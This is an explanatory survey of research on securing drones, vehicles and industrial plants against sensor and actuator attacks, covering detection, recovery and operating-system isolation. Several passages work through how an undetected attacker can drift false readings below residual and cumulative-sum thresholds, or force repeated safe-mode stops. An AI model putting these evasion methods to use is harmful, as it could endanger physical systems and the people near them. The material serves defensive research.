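Engineers can derive some models from physics, as with the water tank. The acidity of the treated water is harder to model because it responds to the pump nonlinearly and after a delay. Urbina and colleagues therefore fitted several models to the plant's recorded behaviour, a method called system identification. They calculated how quickly an undetected attacker could bring the pH below 5, where the acid damages the plant's membranes. This took less than 3 minutes when the detector used a linear model and more than 5 minutes when it used the most detailed nonlinear one. A more accurate model limits how far an attacker can falsify readings without being detected, but in this case it only delayed the damage.

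In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018), Choi, Lee and colleagues applied system identification to drones and ground rovers. They call the fitted equations "control invariants" because the equations describe how a vehicle should always respond to its targets, given its weight, shape and control program. All four-rotor drones can share one template with unknown coefficients. To find the coefficients, the team flew test missions, recorded the targets and the vehicle's responses, and chose the values that fit best.

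The tool then adds the check to the vehicle's main control loop, even without the source code. The check adds up the differences between predicted and measured angles over a short window and raises an alarm if the total is too large. The total resets to zero after each window, so a brief gust of wind does not count for long. On 11 real and simulated vehicles, the check increased running time by less than 2.3% and caused no false alarms in normal operation.

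A neural network can also learn to predict the next readings from recordings of normal operation. This requires no equations, but it can work badly when normal operation changes, as the chemical plant tests described below show.

### A slow attack that raises no alarm

An attacker can make the false reading grow slowly enough for the estimate to follow it. Consider a drone whose estimator has a gain of 0.5, with no noise or wind. An attacker adds an error to its measured position that grows by 0.02 m at each step. The residual then follows a simple rule:

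$$r(t+1)=0.5\,r(t)+0.02$$

Each correction halves the residual, and the attacker then adds another 0.02 m. The residual therefore approaches 0.04 m, where each correction removes as much as the attacker adds.

| Step | Error in the reading | Error in the estimate | Residual | *S*, with *b* = 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 m | 0 | 0.02 m | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 m | 0.025 m | 0.035 m | 0 |
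| 20 | 0.40 m | 0.36 m | 0.04 m | 0 |
| 200 | 4.00 m | 3.96 m | 0.04 m | 0 |

The residual never reaches the allowance of 0.05 m, so *S* stays at zero and no alarm sounds, however low the threshold. At 20 steps a second, the estimate drifts by 0.4 m every second and is almost 4 m wrong after ten seconds. If the drone is meant to hover, its controller keeps the estimated position still by flying the drone against the drift at 0.4 m a second.

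The estimator's feedback hides the attack. Each correction moves the estimate towards the false reading, so the next prediction already includes most of the error. If the software ignored the readings and predicted the position from commands alone, the residual would equal the whole false error. With a threshold of 0.3 m, the alarm would sound after eight steps, or 0.4 seconds. But a prediction without corrections also accumulates ordinary errors. If the drone flies at 10 m/s and the model's speed is wrong by 1%, the prediction drifts by 0.1 m a second and would soon cause false alarms.

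The machine's controller can hide an attack in much the same way. The simplified program that Choi and colleagues print does not use sensor readings to correct the predicted angle, so a false reading cannot pull the prediction toward it. But the drone's controller adjusts the rotors until the reported angle matches the target. If the attacker increases the error in the readings slowly, the reported angle keeps following the target as predicted while the true angle drifts away. The tilted drone would accelerate sideways, so a separate check on its position or speed might still catch the attack.

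### How much damage remains possible

The cumulative-sum test does limit how fast an undetected attacker can move the estimate. For the drone above, if *S* has stayed below a threshold *τ* for *N* steps, the error in the estimate is at most

$$L\,(N\,b+\tau)$$

With a threshold of 0.3 m, this is 0.15 m plus 0.025 m for each step (0.5 m a second). The example attack comes close to this limit. The limit applies only to the speed of the drift, so the total error can grow for as long as the attack lasts. A smaller allowance *b* would slow the drift, but *b* has to stay above the usual noise. If engineers raised *b* to 0.1 m for windy weather, the permitted drift would double to 1 m a second.

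For some machines, the total error has a limit too. Murguia and Ruths prove this for stable processes, which return to equilibrium by themselves. If the drone's dynamics removed a tenth of any error at each step, an attacker who held the residual at 0.05 m could shift the estimate by at most 0.25 m. The drone's position does not correct itself like this, so the error keeps growing. In an unstable process, the error can grow faster and faster.

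Murguia and Ruths also compared the two tests for stable processes, assuming an attacker who knows the model, the readings and the current value of *S*. Their long-run limit on the error is √(*α*/*b*) times as large for the chi-squared test, where *α* is that test's threshold. For two sensors, this factor falls from about 2.1 at a false-alarm rate of 1% to about 1.5 at 10%. They state that it is at least two, but their formula gives that only for rates near 1%.

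Detection rates don't help much in comparing tests against such an attacker, who by definition is never detected. Urbina and colleagues instead measure how much damage an undetected attack can do per unit of time, and plot this against the average time between false alarms. They tried this on a tank whose inlet should close when the level reaches 0.8 m and which overflows at 1.1 m. The attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, so the inlet stayed open too long.

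The single-step test prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented an overflow at a threshold that caused one false alarm every 170 minutes on average, which is still about eight a day for one tank. This rate is a rough estimate because it comes from an eight-hour run with about three false alarms.

Slow attacks also work on vehicles. *Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) found that false data kept below the thresholds of control-invariant and Kalman-filter monitors could push a drone more than 100 m off course on a 5 km mission.

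One way to catch them is to check the signs of the residuals. In normal operation, positive and negative residuals should be about equally common, and the chance of 20 positive residuals in a row is about one in a million. In the drone example, all of them are positive. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) proposes a detector based on these signs, and *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a randomness check to existing tests. The attacker can respond by mixing large residuals of one sign with tiny ones of the other. Requiring both signs to be equally common therefore halves the drift that a fixed limit on each residual allows, but does not stop it.

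In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) compare each measured state with a weighted average of the states just before it. Their test performed about as well as an optimal cumulative-sum test and does not require the exact distribution of the noise. They also prove that it rarely misses an attack above a minimum energy, but the proof does not cover weaker attacks.

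### Building rules into the prediction

*LogiC-Diff*, a defence by An, Stankovic and Ma (2026), repairs suspicious data instead of raising an alarm. It protects neural networks that forecast sensor readings, using rules about how the system should behave. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about values over time. One rule may require a reading to stay between two limits throughout an interval. Another may require a second reading to reach a certain level within a set time after the first one does, and a third may limit how much the average changes from one period to the next.

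The repair has four steps:

1. The software changes the input just enough to satisfy the rules. If a reading is above its upper limit, for example, the software lowers it to the limit.
2. A diffusion network adds noise to the original input and estimates the clean data, using the result of the first step as guidance.
3. The software blends the two versions, with a weight it learned in training. If the rules give 100, the network gives 80 and the network's weight is 0.7, the repaired value is 86.
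4. The forecasting network uses the repaired input, and a second round of the same process corrects its forecast.

The test used hourly traffic and air-quality data from Los Angeles. The network used 24 hours of data to forecast the next six hours.

| Condition | No defence | Better of two adversarially trained networks | LogiC-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.154 | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| Missing readings | 0.469 | 0.484 | 0.246 |
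| False amounts added to readings | 0.197 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Old readings replayed | 0.538 | 0.438 | 0.207 |
| Adaptive attack that follows the rules | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.201 |
| Adaptive attack averaged over random runs | 0.355 | 0.282 | 0.238 |

*Mean squared forecast error, from An and colleagues. Lower is better.*

LogiC-Diff helped most when readings were missing or outdated, because these gaps and delays break the pattern expected over time. It helped less against small false changes to readings, which can satisfy every rule. A slow attack can also stay within a limit on how much the average changes, just as it can stay within the allowance *b*.

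The results against adaptive attacks are encouraging. The attacker in the last row knew the defence, approximated the steps that have no usable gradient and averaged over 20 random runs. The attack raised LogiC-Diff's error by about half compared with clean data, while the undefended network's error more than doubled.

In recordings from 47 drone flights, LogiC-Diff had the lowest error under six of eight attacks. It cut the error from 1.23 to 0.33 against replayed data. An adversarially trained network did about as well against false amounts added to the data and against one of the gradient-based attacks.

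LogiC-Diff's rules guide its forecasts but do not guarantee that the forecasts will follow them. Even on clean data, the forecasts satisfied only 88% of the rules. Removing some rules or loosening their limits did little harm, but rules that were too tight or contradicted each other made the forecasts noticeably worse. All the tests used recorded data, so the forecasts never influenced a machine, and it is unclear how much safer they would make a controller.

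### Retraining against new attacks

*Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes Evo-Defender, which trains an industrial detector on attacks it has missed. An automatic attacker searches for new ways to disturb the system and favours those whose effects differ from earlier ones. The detector, a small neural network, labels short stretches of sensor and actuator data as normal or abnormal. After each run, the software retrains the detector on its missed attacks and false alarms, together with a few representative older examples. The older examples help because a network trained only on new data tends to forget what it learned before.

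The team compared Evo-Defender with three neural networks that predict the next readings and test the difference between the predicted and actual readings. They used a simulated chemical plant and a real robot arm that stacks six plastic blocks into a pyramid.

| Detector | Plant: attacks detected | Plant: recordings with false alarms | Robot: attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo-Defender | 89 of 103 | 7 of 103 | 38 of 44 |
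| LSTM predictor | 103 of 103 | 36 of 103 | 14 of 44 |
| CNN predictor | 103 of 103 | 38 of 103 | 8 of 44 |
| GRU predictor | 103 of 103 | 36 of 103 | 5 of 44 |

*Results on attacks not used in training, from Hu and colleagues. No detector gave false alarms on the robot.*

At the plant, the predictors caught every attack but gave false alarms in more than a third of the recordings. Hu and colleagues had added small sensor drifts that the plant can tolerate, and the predictors flagged them as attacks. Evo-Defender had been trained on such drifts and mostly did not flag them, but it missed 14 attacks. An operator who has time to investigate many alarms might prefer a predictor. A detector that ignores drift can also miss an attack that imitates it.

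On the robot, the predictors missed most attacks because nearly all the signals are either on or off. One wrong signal among the 51 between the controller and the rest of the robot cell raises the average error by only about 0.02. Evo-Defender caught almost three times as many attacks as the best predictor.

The test attacks were new, but the same automatic attacker generated them, so a person with a different strategy might find gaps in the defence. The search also rewarded attacks that pushed readings far from normal, which makes it a weak test of the defence against slow, hidden attacks. This kind of training would be hard to do at a working chemical plant, because more than 90% of the attacks on the simulated plant forced it to shut down. The operator would need an accurate simulator.

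### Objects outside the machine

A model of a car's dynamics predicts how the car responds to its commands, but it can't be used to check whether those commands suit the road. If a sticker hides a stop sign, the car keeps its commanded speed, and if a false LiDAR object triggers braking, the car slows as commanded. In both cases, the residual between measured and predicted speed stays near zero.

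The same gap exists in models for drones and rovers. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, monitor 18 quantities, including position, speed, acceleration, tilt and magnetic heading, all of which describe the vehicle's own state. The researchers assume there are no obstacles in its path and leave obstacle avoidance to other software.

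A tracker can predict how another vehicle will move, but less precisely, because it has no access to that driver's commands. If the other car can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², its position half a second ahead is uncertain by about 0.6 m in either direction. A check has to allow for this uncertainty, so it can miss false data that stays within that range. Motion is also little help in identifying a stationary object, which still takes other evidence, such as the size and texture that PhySense uses.

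Even for the machine's own motion, a large residual does not identify its cause. A false position reading, a failing rotor and a strong gust can all produce one, and each requires a different response.

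## Recovering after an alarm, and the feedback this creates

After an alarm, some part of the software has to act, for example by slowing a car or levelling a drone, and the machine keeps moving in the meantime. Lu, Zhang and colleagues define recovery in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) as bringing the machine's physical state back to a target condition, such as a car parked on the shoulder of the road. Their survey covers only 30 papers from 2014 to 2023, and they note that far more research deals with detection.

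### The time budget

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and an attack has hidden an obstacle 30 m ahead. The car needs 15 m to brake, so it must start braking within the next 15 m. Detection, diagnosis and switching to a safe response all have to finish by then:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{switch}}\;\le\;\frac{d-d_{\text{brake}}}{v}=\frac{30-15}{13.4}\approx 1.1\ \text{s}$$

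At 20 frames a second, the 1.1 seconds available is 22 frames. A cumulative-sum test that raises its alarm at the eleventh step uses half of them. A diagnosis that compares four successive states may take another four, which leaves seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, for the software to switch and the brakes to engage. If braking starts 0.2 seconds too late, the car hits the obstacle at about 13 mph.

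| Speed | Deceleration | Braking distance | Time left | Frames left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 6.0 m/s² | 15 m | 1.1 s | 22 |
| 35 mph | 6.0 m/s² | 20 m | 0.6 s | 12 |
| 40 mph | 6.0 m/s² | 27 m | 0.2 s | 3 |
| 30 mph | 3.4 m/s² | 26 m | 0.3 s | 5 |

*Time before the car must brake for an obstacle 30 m ahead.*

The same detector can be fast enough at 30 mph and useless at 40, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

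Industrial plants often have more time, but their valves and heaters also respond slowly. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, give the example of a water tank that normally stands at level 80, triggers an alarm at 90 and overflows at 100. An attacker makes the tank fill quickly just before the alarm, so the level has reached 96 by the time recovery begins. The operator correctly closes the inlet valve, but the valve takes about 3 seconds to close, and the level rises by 1.5 units a second. The level therefore reaches about 100.5, and the tank overflows.

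Abbas and colleagues built a tool that searches for attacks in which the alarm comes too late for the plant's recovery procedure to work safely. They ran it on three test plants: a miniature factory, a chemical process and a water treatment system. The alarm came too late in 392 of 517 attack scenarios (76%). Because the tool searches for late alarms, this figure does not estimate how often real attacks would cause them. Two other attack generators, which did not search for late alarms, produced them in 7% and 8% of their scenarios.

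Better detectors helped only a little. Two recently published ones raised the alarm early enough in 28% and 20% of the 392 cases. The researchers also reconfigured the plants with earlier alarms, limits on how fast actuators could change, and additional, more gradual recovery steps, which reduced failures from 392 to 111. Earlier alarms usually mean more false ones, but this comparison included only attacks, so it did not measure false alarms.

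### Replacing what the sensor reports

Some recovery methods leave the normal controller in charge and correct its input. Lu and colleagues call this shallow recovery, as opposed to deep recovery, in which a dedicated controller takes over.

The simplest correction is to replace the suspect reading with a model's prediction. If a drone's gyroscope is under attack, for example, the software can calculate the tilt from the last reliable estimate and the commands sent to the rotors since then.

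The calculation needs a starting point that the attack has not corrupted, so the software can save the drone's estimated states in successive time windows. After an alarm, it discards the current window, takes the latest state from the previous one and calculates forward to work out where the drone should be now. The drone does not fly back to the stored position.

The windows must be long enough for the detector to notice a slow attack. Dash and colleagues chose windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds for their drones and rovers because slow attacks on satellite positioning went undetected for about that long. But an attack can still begin near the end of one window and cause an alarm in the next, which leaves false data in the supposedly clean window. This happened in two simulated flights, where the attacks had moved the drone 2.1 and 3.3 m off its path, though it recovered both times. Keeping an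 extra window would reduce this risk, but the prediction would start from older data and be less accurate.

### Excluding only the attacked sensors

An earlier method, which Dash and colleagues call LQR-O, excludes every sensor after an alarm, including those not under attack. They tested it on a real drone with false satellite-positioning and accelerometer data. The drone was supposed to climb to 10 m, but without live readings the software calculated that it was still too low and sent it up to 18 m. During a second attack, the drone took about 20 seconds longer to land and came down 15 m from its target.

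Their own system, DeLorean, tries to keep the good sensors. After an alarm, it works as follows:

1. For each of the 18 quantities it monitors, DeLorean calculates the change between the two latest states and between the two states before those.
2. It compares both changes with a limit. The limit is the median change plus three standard deviations, measured in 15 to 25 missions without an attack.
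3. If both changes exceed the limit, DeLorean excludes the sensor that supplies that quantity. False tilt angles, for instance, implicate the gyroscope.
4. It calculates the missing quantities from the stored state, combines them with live readings from the other sensors and passes the result to a recovery controller.

The comparison works much like a rule that two large changes indicate an attack, although Dash and colleagues present it as a probabilistic graph. It suits sudden changes better than slow drift. In 100 simulated missions with up to four types of sensor under attack, DeLorean correctly identified the attacked sensors 95% of the time on average. Methods that compared each residual with a threshold did so 56% to 63% of the time.

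The team then compared DeLorean's recovery with that of LQR-O and of SSR and PID-Piper, which both rely on a model of the vehicle. A mission succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 m of its destination without crashing or stalling.

| Types of sensor attacked | SSR | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean | Delay, LQR-O | Delay, DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
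| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

*Share of simulated missions that succeeded, and the increase in mission time, from Dash and colleagues.*

The model-based methods largely failed once the attack affected two types of sensor. DeLorean's advantage over LQR-O shrank as it lost more sensors, and when all five types were under attack, the two methods behaved the same way.

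On three real drones and a ground rover, DeLorean succeeded in every mission with up to three types of sensor under attack and in 80% of missions with all five, and no vehicle crashed. When the team repeated the flight that had sent the LQR-O drone up to 18 m, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 m of the intended path and landed it at the destination. It increased the flight software's processor time by 5.5% to 9.2% and used about half a megabyte of memory. Under attack, it also increased battery use by 14% to 22%, mainly because the motors worked harder and ran longer. The researchers created all these attacks by changing sensor values in software, so the vehicles never faced real acoustic or radio interference.

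### SpecGuard: recovery that follows the mission's rules

A drone can avoid a crash and still fly into restricted airspace. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) trains a recovery controller to follow 12 rules found in common autopilot software, such as keeping 5 m from obstacles, staying inside a geofence and flying between a minimum and a maximum altitude. It expresses the rules in signal temporal logic, the language LogiC-Diff also uses.

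The controller is a neural network that learns by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). At each step it picks one of six movements: forward, back, left, right, up or down. It then receives a reward that depends on how well the vehicle is following the rules. For the rule that a drone must stay within *a* metres of its route, the reward at a distance *f* is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(f-a)}}\quad\text{for } f<a,\qquad \rho=0\quad\text{for } f>a$$

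With *a* = 10 and *k* = 1, the reward is 0.99 at 5 m and 0.73 at 9 m. A yes-or-no reward would be 1 at both distances, so it would give the controller no information about how close it was to breaking the rule. In simulated flights without an attack, controllers trained on yes-or-no rewards had a violation rate of about 25%, while those trained on graded rewards broke no rules.

In a second stage of training, SpecGuard flies against an attacking program that earns a reward whenever SpecGuard fails. DeLorean's state reconstruction makes this training practical by limiting how far the false data can distort the controller's input.

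The team tried SpecGuard both as the vehicle's permanent controller and as a backup that takes over after an alarm. The backup version needed about 5 hours of training instead of 20 and brought vehicles back into compliance three times as fast, so the team used it for the remaining tests.

An evaluation of SpecGuard compared it with five earlier methods, running 1,200 simulated missions with each. Every attack affected one type of sensor and would have caused a violation if nothing had stopped it. SpecGuard failed to prevent 13.5% of these violations, compared with 66% to 79% for the other methods. It completed 92% of the missions, versus 38% to 46% for the others. Slow attacks made little difference to SpecGuard's results.

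DeLorean was one of the methods that completed only about 46% of missions, although in its own tests it had completed every mission with one attacked sensor. The SpecGuard tests were harder because the vehicle had to finish within 5 m of its target instead of 10 m, and many flights were among buildings and other obstacles, which DeLorean does not try to avoid. The vehicle hit something in 81% of DeLorean's failures, while SpecGuard had no collisions, even in the missions it failed to complete.

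Both parts of the design matter. The violation rate rose to 60% when the original controller used reconstructed states, and to 68% when the learned controller was trained without state reconstruction. SpecGuard coped fairly well with unfamiliar surroundings, with a violation rate of 14% when it was trained in suburbs and tested among high-rise buildings. Attacking satellite positioning and the gyroscope together raised the rate to 24%.

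The researchers also flew 20 missions with a real drone and drove 20 with a real rover. The drone completed 90% of its missions and the rover all of them. There were again no collisions, but with only 40 missions, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 7%. SpecGuard increased processor time by 15.3% on the drone and 13.7% on the rover, about twice DeLorean's overhead, and delayed missions by 6% to 7%. The study did not cover attacks on cameras or LiDAR.

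### Handing over to a simpler controller

Nobody has proved that SpecGuard's neural network will always keep the vehicle safe. Engineers can get stronger guarantees from a controller simple enough to analyse mathematically. For some machines, stopping is enough. *CyFence* (2025) recommends stopping for anti-lock brakes, where the safe action is always the same, but notes that this is harder to apply to more complex systems. More generally, it suggests a second controller that takes over when the first one fails.

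A runtime enforcer is a small program that checks each command and replaces any that would be unsafe. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (de Niz, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that can brake at 10 m/s². Its LiDAR detects obstacles 20 m away, which allows a speed of 20 m/s, while its sonar detects them only 5 m away, which allows 10 m/s. If the LiDAR fails at full speed, the enforcer cannot switch to sonar immediately, because the vehicle would need 20 m to stop but could detect obstacles only 5 m ahead. The enforcer therefore brakes first and switches to sonar once the speed is below 10 m/s.

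Slowing from 20 to 10 m/s takes 15 m, and stopping from there takes another 5 m. This uses all of the 20 m that the LiDAR last measured as clear, so the plan has no margin. A delay of a tenth of a second before braking would add 2 m to the stopping distance. The calculation also assumes that nothing moves into the gap.

Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees*, decide when to switch by measuring how quickly the machine is approaching the edge of its safe region. They describe the region with a function *B*(*x*) that is negative inside it and zero at the edge. Near the edge, the machine may approach no faster than

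$$\dot B(x)\le -\bar\delta\,B(x)$$

The constant δ̄ sets how cautious the rule is. If it is 0.5 per second, a drone 10 m below its height limit may climb at up to 5 m/s, but at 2 m below the limit it may climb at only 1 m/s. If the drone climbs faster than the rule allows, the software raises an alarm and switches to a safe controller.

Garg and colleagues prove that their test, in its basic form, never misses an attack that would push the machine out of the safe region, although it can raise false alarms. They demonstrated it in a simulation of a four-rotor drone with one motor under attack. The guarantee applies to false commands to motors and other actuators. It holds only if the actuators the attacker cannot reach are strong enough to keep the machine safe and the machine's state is measured correctly. An attacker who falsifies the altitude reading can make a drone at its height limit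 appear to be well below that limit.

### Restarting faster than the machine can fall

Malware can corrupt the controller itself, and restarting from a clean copy removes anything that exists only in working memory. A web server that restarted every second would lose most of its traffic, but a moving machine can tolerate brief gaps in control because its inertia carries it through them. After each restart, the software can determine the machine's position from its sensors.

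*FIRED* (2017) uses this effect as a defence. The controller restarts at frequent intervals whether or not there has been an alarm, and each restart changes something about the program, so a successful attack may not work a second time. Each interval has to cover the restart, the time the software needs to regain stable control and a period of normal operation.

On a real motorcycle engine running at 4,500 revolutions a minute, the control unit took 20 milliseconds to restart and about another 39 to resynchronise with the engine. It could restart every 125 milliseconds without noticeably slowing the engine, which left about 66 milliseconds of normal operation in each cycle.

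The test on a four-rotor drone was harder because a full restart took 1.5 seconds, and the drone often crashed. The researchers then saved a snapshot of the memory just after start-up, which the controller could restore in 3 milliseconds. The drone then hovered steadily with one restart a second. At shorter intervals it wobbled, according to both the flight data and 20 students who watched videos of the flights. In wind from a row of fans, the drone rolled less with restarts every 8 seconds than every second, so a controller could lengthen the interval in bad weather.

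The drone's one-second restart interval may be too long for full protection, because rewriting the smallest block of the controller's permanent memory takes about 0.67 seconds and could finish between restarts. Restarts every 125 milliseconds would interrupt the rewrite.

Restarts also use up some of the available time. *FIRED* estimates that a brake controller that lost 20 of every 125 milliseconds would brake about 14% less strongly. For the car at 30 mph, this would lengthen the braking distance from 15 to about 17.4 m and cut the time left from 1.1 to 0.9 seconds.

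*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) calculates restart times instead of finding them by trial and error. After each restart, the software works out every state the machine could reach if an attacker had full control until the end of the next restart. It then schedules that restart early enough for a safety controller to bring the machine back from any of those states. The paper proves that this keeps the machine safe if the model of its motion is correct.

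A false sensor signal is still present after the software restarts. Restarting may even help the attacker, because the estimator loses the earlier readings that would have exposed the false ones.

### Prediction errors grow while a sensor is excluded

Once the software excludes a sensor, nothing corrects the prediction that replaces it. Suppose a drone has excluded satellite positioning and calculates its position from an accelerometer with a small constant error *b*. The position error after *t* seconds is

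$$e(t)=\tfrac12\,b\,t^2$$

With *b* = 0.05 m/s², the error is 1.2 m after 7 seconds, 5.6 m after 15 and 22.5 m after 30. A drone that has to stay within 10 m of its route therefore has at most 20 seconds to land, slow down or find another source of position data. This time limit for recovery depends on which sensors remain usable.

The growing error also makes it hard to readmit the sensor. If the attack stops after 15 seconds, the satellite position will be correct again but will differ from the prediction by 5.6 m. A detector with a fixed limit of 3 m would reject the good reading and let the prediction drift further. Engineers can widen the limit as the prediction becomes less certain, but then a false position 5 m off would also pass.

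A measurement that does not depend on the drifting prediction would help the software decide when to trust a sensor again. Software can test an active sensor by switching off its emitter, as PyCRA does. Visual tracking of the ground can confirm a drone's speed. The software could also require a run of consistent readings while the vehicle is turning or changing speed, and then give the sensor a small weight at first. These conditions are plausible, but the drone experiments provide no evidence for them, because DeLorean and SpecGuard both return to normal control as soon as the detector stops reporting an attack.

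### Recovery can cause new problems

A recovery manoeuvre may look abnormal to the detector. DeLorean's limits come from ordinary missions, and a sudden climb or hard turn could exceed them even when every sensor is working correctly. DeLorean might then exclude a good sensor and make the next manoeuvre worse. In simulated flights with a 15 km/h wind and no attack, DeLorean wrongly flagged a sensor 5% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for the residual methods. Each method had only 20 flights, so the difference is two or three flights, and these tests don't show what happens during a recovery.

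The recovery action can also be dangerous. In one scenario from Abbas and colleagues, a chemical reactor overheats and the operator vents gas to a scrubber that neutralises it. This is the correct procedure, but the attack has already strained the plant, and more venting could send toxic gas through the scrubber untreated. In 170 of the 392 failures they found, recovery similarly pushed some other part of the process past its limit.

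*Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) presents a method for planning recovery in advance. For every state in which the software might detect an attack, the method looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a secure region without passing through any state the attacker could exploit. It applies to actuator attacks on systems that engineers can describe as a set of distinct states.

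### Switching back and forth

Two controllers that are each stable can make a machine unstable if the software keeps switching between them. Bulusu (2025) warns in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* that mode changes can greatly alter a system's stability margins. The handover itself may also disturb the machine if the controllers have different estimates of its position or start from different settings.

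Suppose the control error shrinks at a rate *λ* under either controller, but each switch can multiply it by as much as *μ*. If the software waits a time *τ* between switches, the error shrinks overall only when

$$\mu\,e^{-\lambda\tau}<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau>\frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}$$

If the error halves every second and each switch can triple it, the error can grow by up to 50% per switch when the system switches once a second. Waiting two seconds between switches shrinks it by at least 25% each time. The minimum wait that keeps the error from growing over repeated switches, known as the dwell time, is about 1.6 seconds.

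Recovery can cause this kind of switching even if the attacker does not try to. If the detector ignores an excluded sensor, the alarm may end while the attack continues. The software then readmits the sensor, the false readings return and the alarm sounds again.

In this research, Garg and colleagues come closest to a proven dwell time. After each alarm, their safe controller stays in charge for a fixed period equal to the longest time an attack can last. The designer has to know that maximum in advance, and an attacker with a steady power supply may be able to exceed it.

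Another remedy is to make the condition for returning to normal operation stricter than the condition for leaving it. A drone might switch to its safe controller 5 m from an obstacle but switch back only at 10 m. This gap prevents the software from switching repeatedly at a single boundary. *Technical-Report* (2023), which develops automated proofs of recoverability, uses two such conditions and requires the machine to meet the stricter one within a set time.

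When several machines depend on one another, one slow recovery can endanger all of them. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) proves that a group stays safe if each member recovers quickly enough and waves of attacks are separated by a minimum gap. In a simulation of three linked subsystems, two recovered in 0.012 seconds and the third took 0.14 seconds. The third subsystem's delay pushed the average temperature below its safe limit.

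### When the attacker wants the machine to stop

If every alarm stops the machine, an attacker can stop it by causing an alarm. This may be easier than controlling the machine, since the false signal does not need to be precise or hidden. The attacker may also want the machine to stop. A drone that lands automatically after an alarm may come down in a dangerous place or where the attacker can capture it.

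Abbas and colleagues found an example at a commercial fertiliser plant. Working offline with the plant's control programs and 12 days of recordings, their tool found a way for an attacker to lower the water level in a steam boiler so far that the normal recovery procedure could not restore it. In this scenario, the detector cut off the attacker's access and the emergency system then shut the boiler down safely, but the attack would still have interrupted production. The plant's engineers confirmed the weakness and changed their guidance so that operators would step in earlier and check that the valves were responding.

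A long dwell time makes it easier for an attacker to force stops. If each alarm puts the machine in a safe mode for 10 seconds, one false alarm every 10 seconds can keep it there indefinitely. With a dwell time of 2 seconds, the attacker would need five times as many alarms, but 2 seconds may be too short for a real attack to end or for the controllers to settle.

Making the response less disruptive eases this conflict. SpecGuard deliberately triggered false alarms in simulated flights, and the backup controller broke none of the 12 rules. When wind caused false alarms in DeLorean's tests, unnecessary recovery delayed missions by about 1%, compared with more than 10% for the residual methods. An attacker has less reason to trigger an alarm if the machine can safely continue its task afterward. Neither study tested an attacker who triggered alarms repeatedly to wear down the battery or keep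 the backup controller in charge.

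## Isolation and timing in the operating system

The detectors and recovery controllers described so far usually run on the same computer as the software they check. Malware that controls the operating system can change a detector's threshold, feed it old sensor data or stop it from running. A defence therefore needs protected code and data, its own access to sensors and actuators, and enough processor time to finish before its deadline.

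### Separating the check from the controller

A trusted execution environment isolates a small amount of software from the operating system. Arm's version, TrustZone, divides the processor's work between a "secure world" and a "normal world". The ordinary operating system and its applications run in the normal world. Hardware blocks them from the memory and devices reserved for the secure world, and they can enter the secure world only through fixed entry points.

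*CyFence* uses TrustZone to protect a check on a controller, such as the one in anti-lock brakes. One secure program receives the sensor readings before the controller does and stores the controller's correct settings. Another compares the controller's output with limits calculated from a model of the machine, and a third selects the response if the output falls outside those limits. The controller stays in the normal world, so an attacker who exploits a memory error can still change its settings or output, but not the values that the check uses.

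Moving the whole controller into the secure world would protect it too, but *CyFence* advises against this because more trusted code is harder to verify, and a way of updating the controller there would give attackers another way in. *CyFence* ran its check on an Arm microcontroller and reports negligible overhead. Detection took longer when the altered output was closer to the correct one.

### Keeping the check running

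Protecting a monitor's memory keeps its code intact, but the monitor still cannot do its job if the operating system stops it from running or cuts off its data. Many systems that let protected programs, or "enclaves", use ordinary operating-system services leave scheduling to the operating system. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb, Chen et al., 2026) explains that an attacker who controls the operating system can kill an enclave or slow it down by handling its memory requests late. If the enclave asks for a file or a network message and waits for the answer, the attacker decides how long it waits. An attacker who controls a sensor's driver can also cut off the sensor's data.

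To guarantee that an enclave keeps running, the trusted software must control several parts of the hardware:

- **Memory**, so that the operating system cannot read or change the enclave.
- **Devices and their interrupts**, so that it cannot disconnect a critical sensor or motor.
- **A timer that the operating system cannot switch off**, which regularly returns the processor to the trusted software.
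- **Power and clock speed**, because an attacker could otherwise slow the whole processor.

Ringmaster runs a small real-time operating system in the secure world that decides when Linux runs. Enclaves can still use Linux for files and networking through io_uring, a Linux feature that keeps two queues in shared memory. An enclave puts a request in one queue, carries on working and later checks the other for the result, so it doesn't get stuck if Linux never responds. Critical devices bypass Linux, because the real-time system has its own small drivers for simple connections such as serial ports.

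The enclave still needs a rule for what to do when an answer doesn't arrive. Suppose it has to send a command within 20 ms, and checking and sending one takes up to 10 ms. It can wait 10 ms for a remote operator's answer, but then it must start preparing its own backup command.

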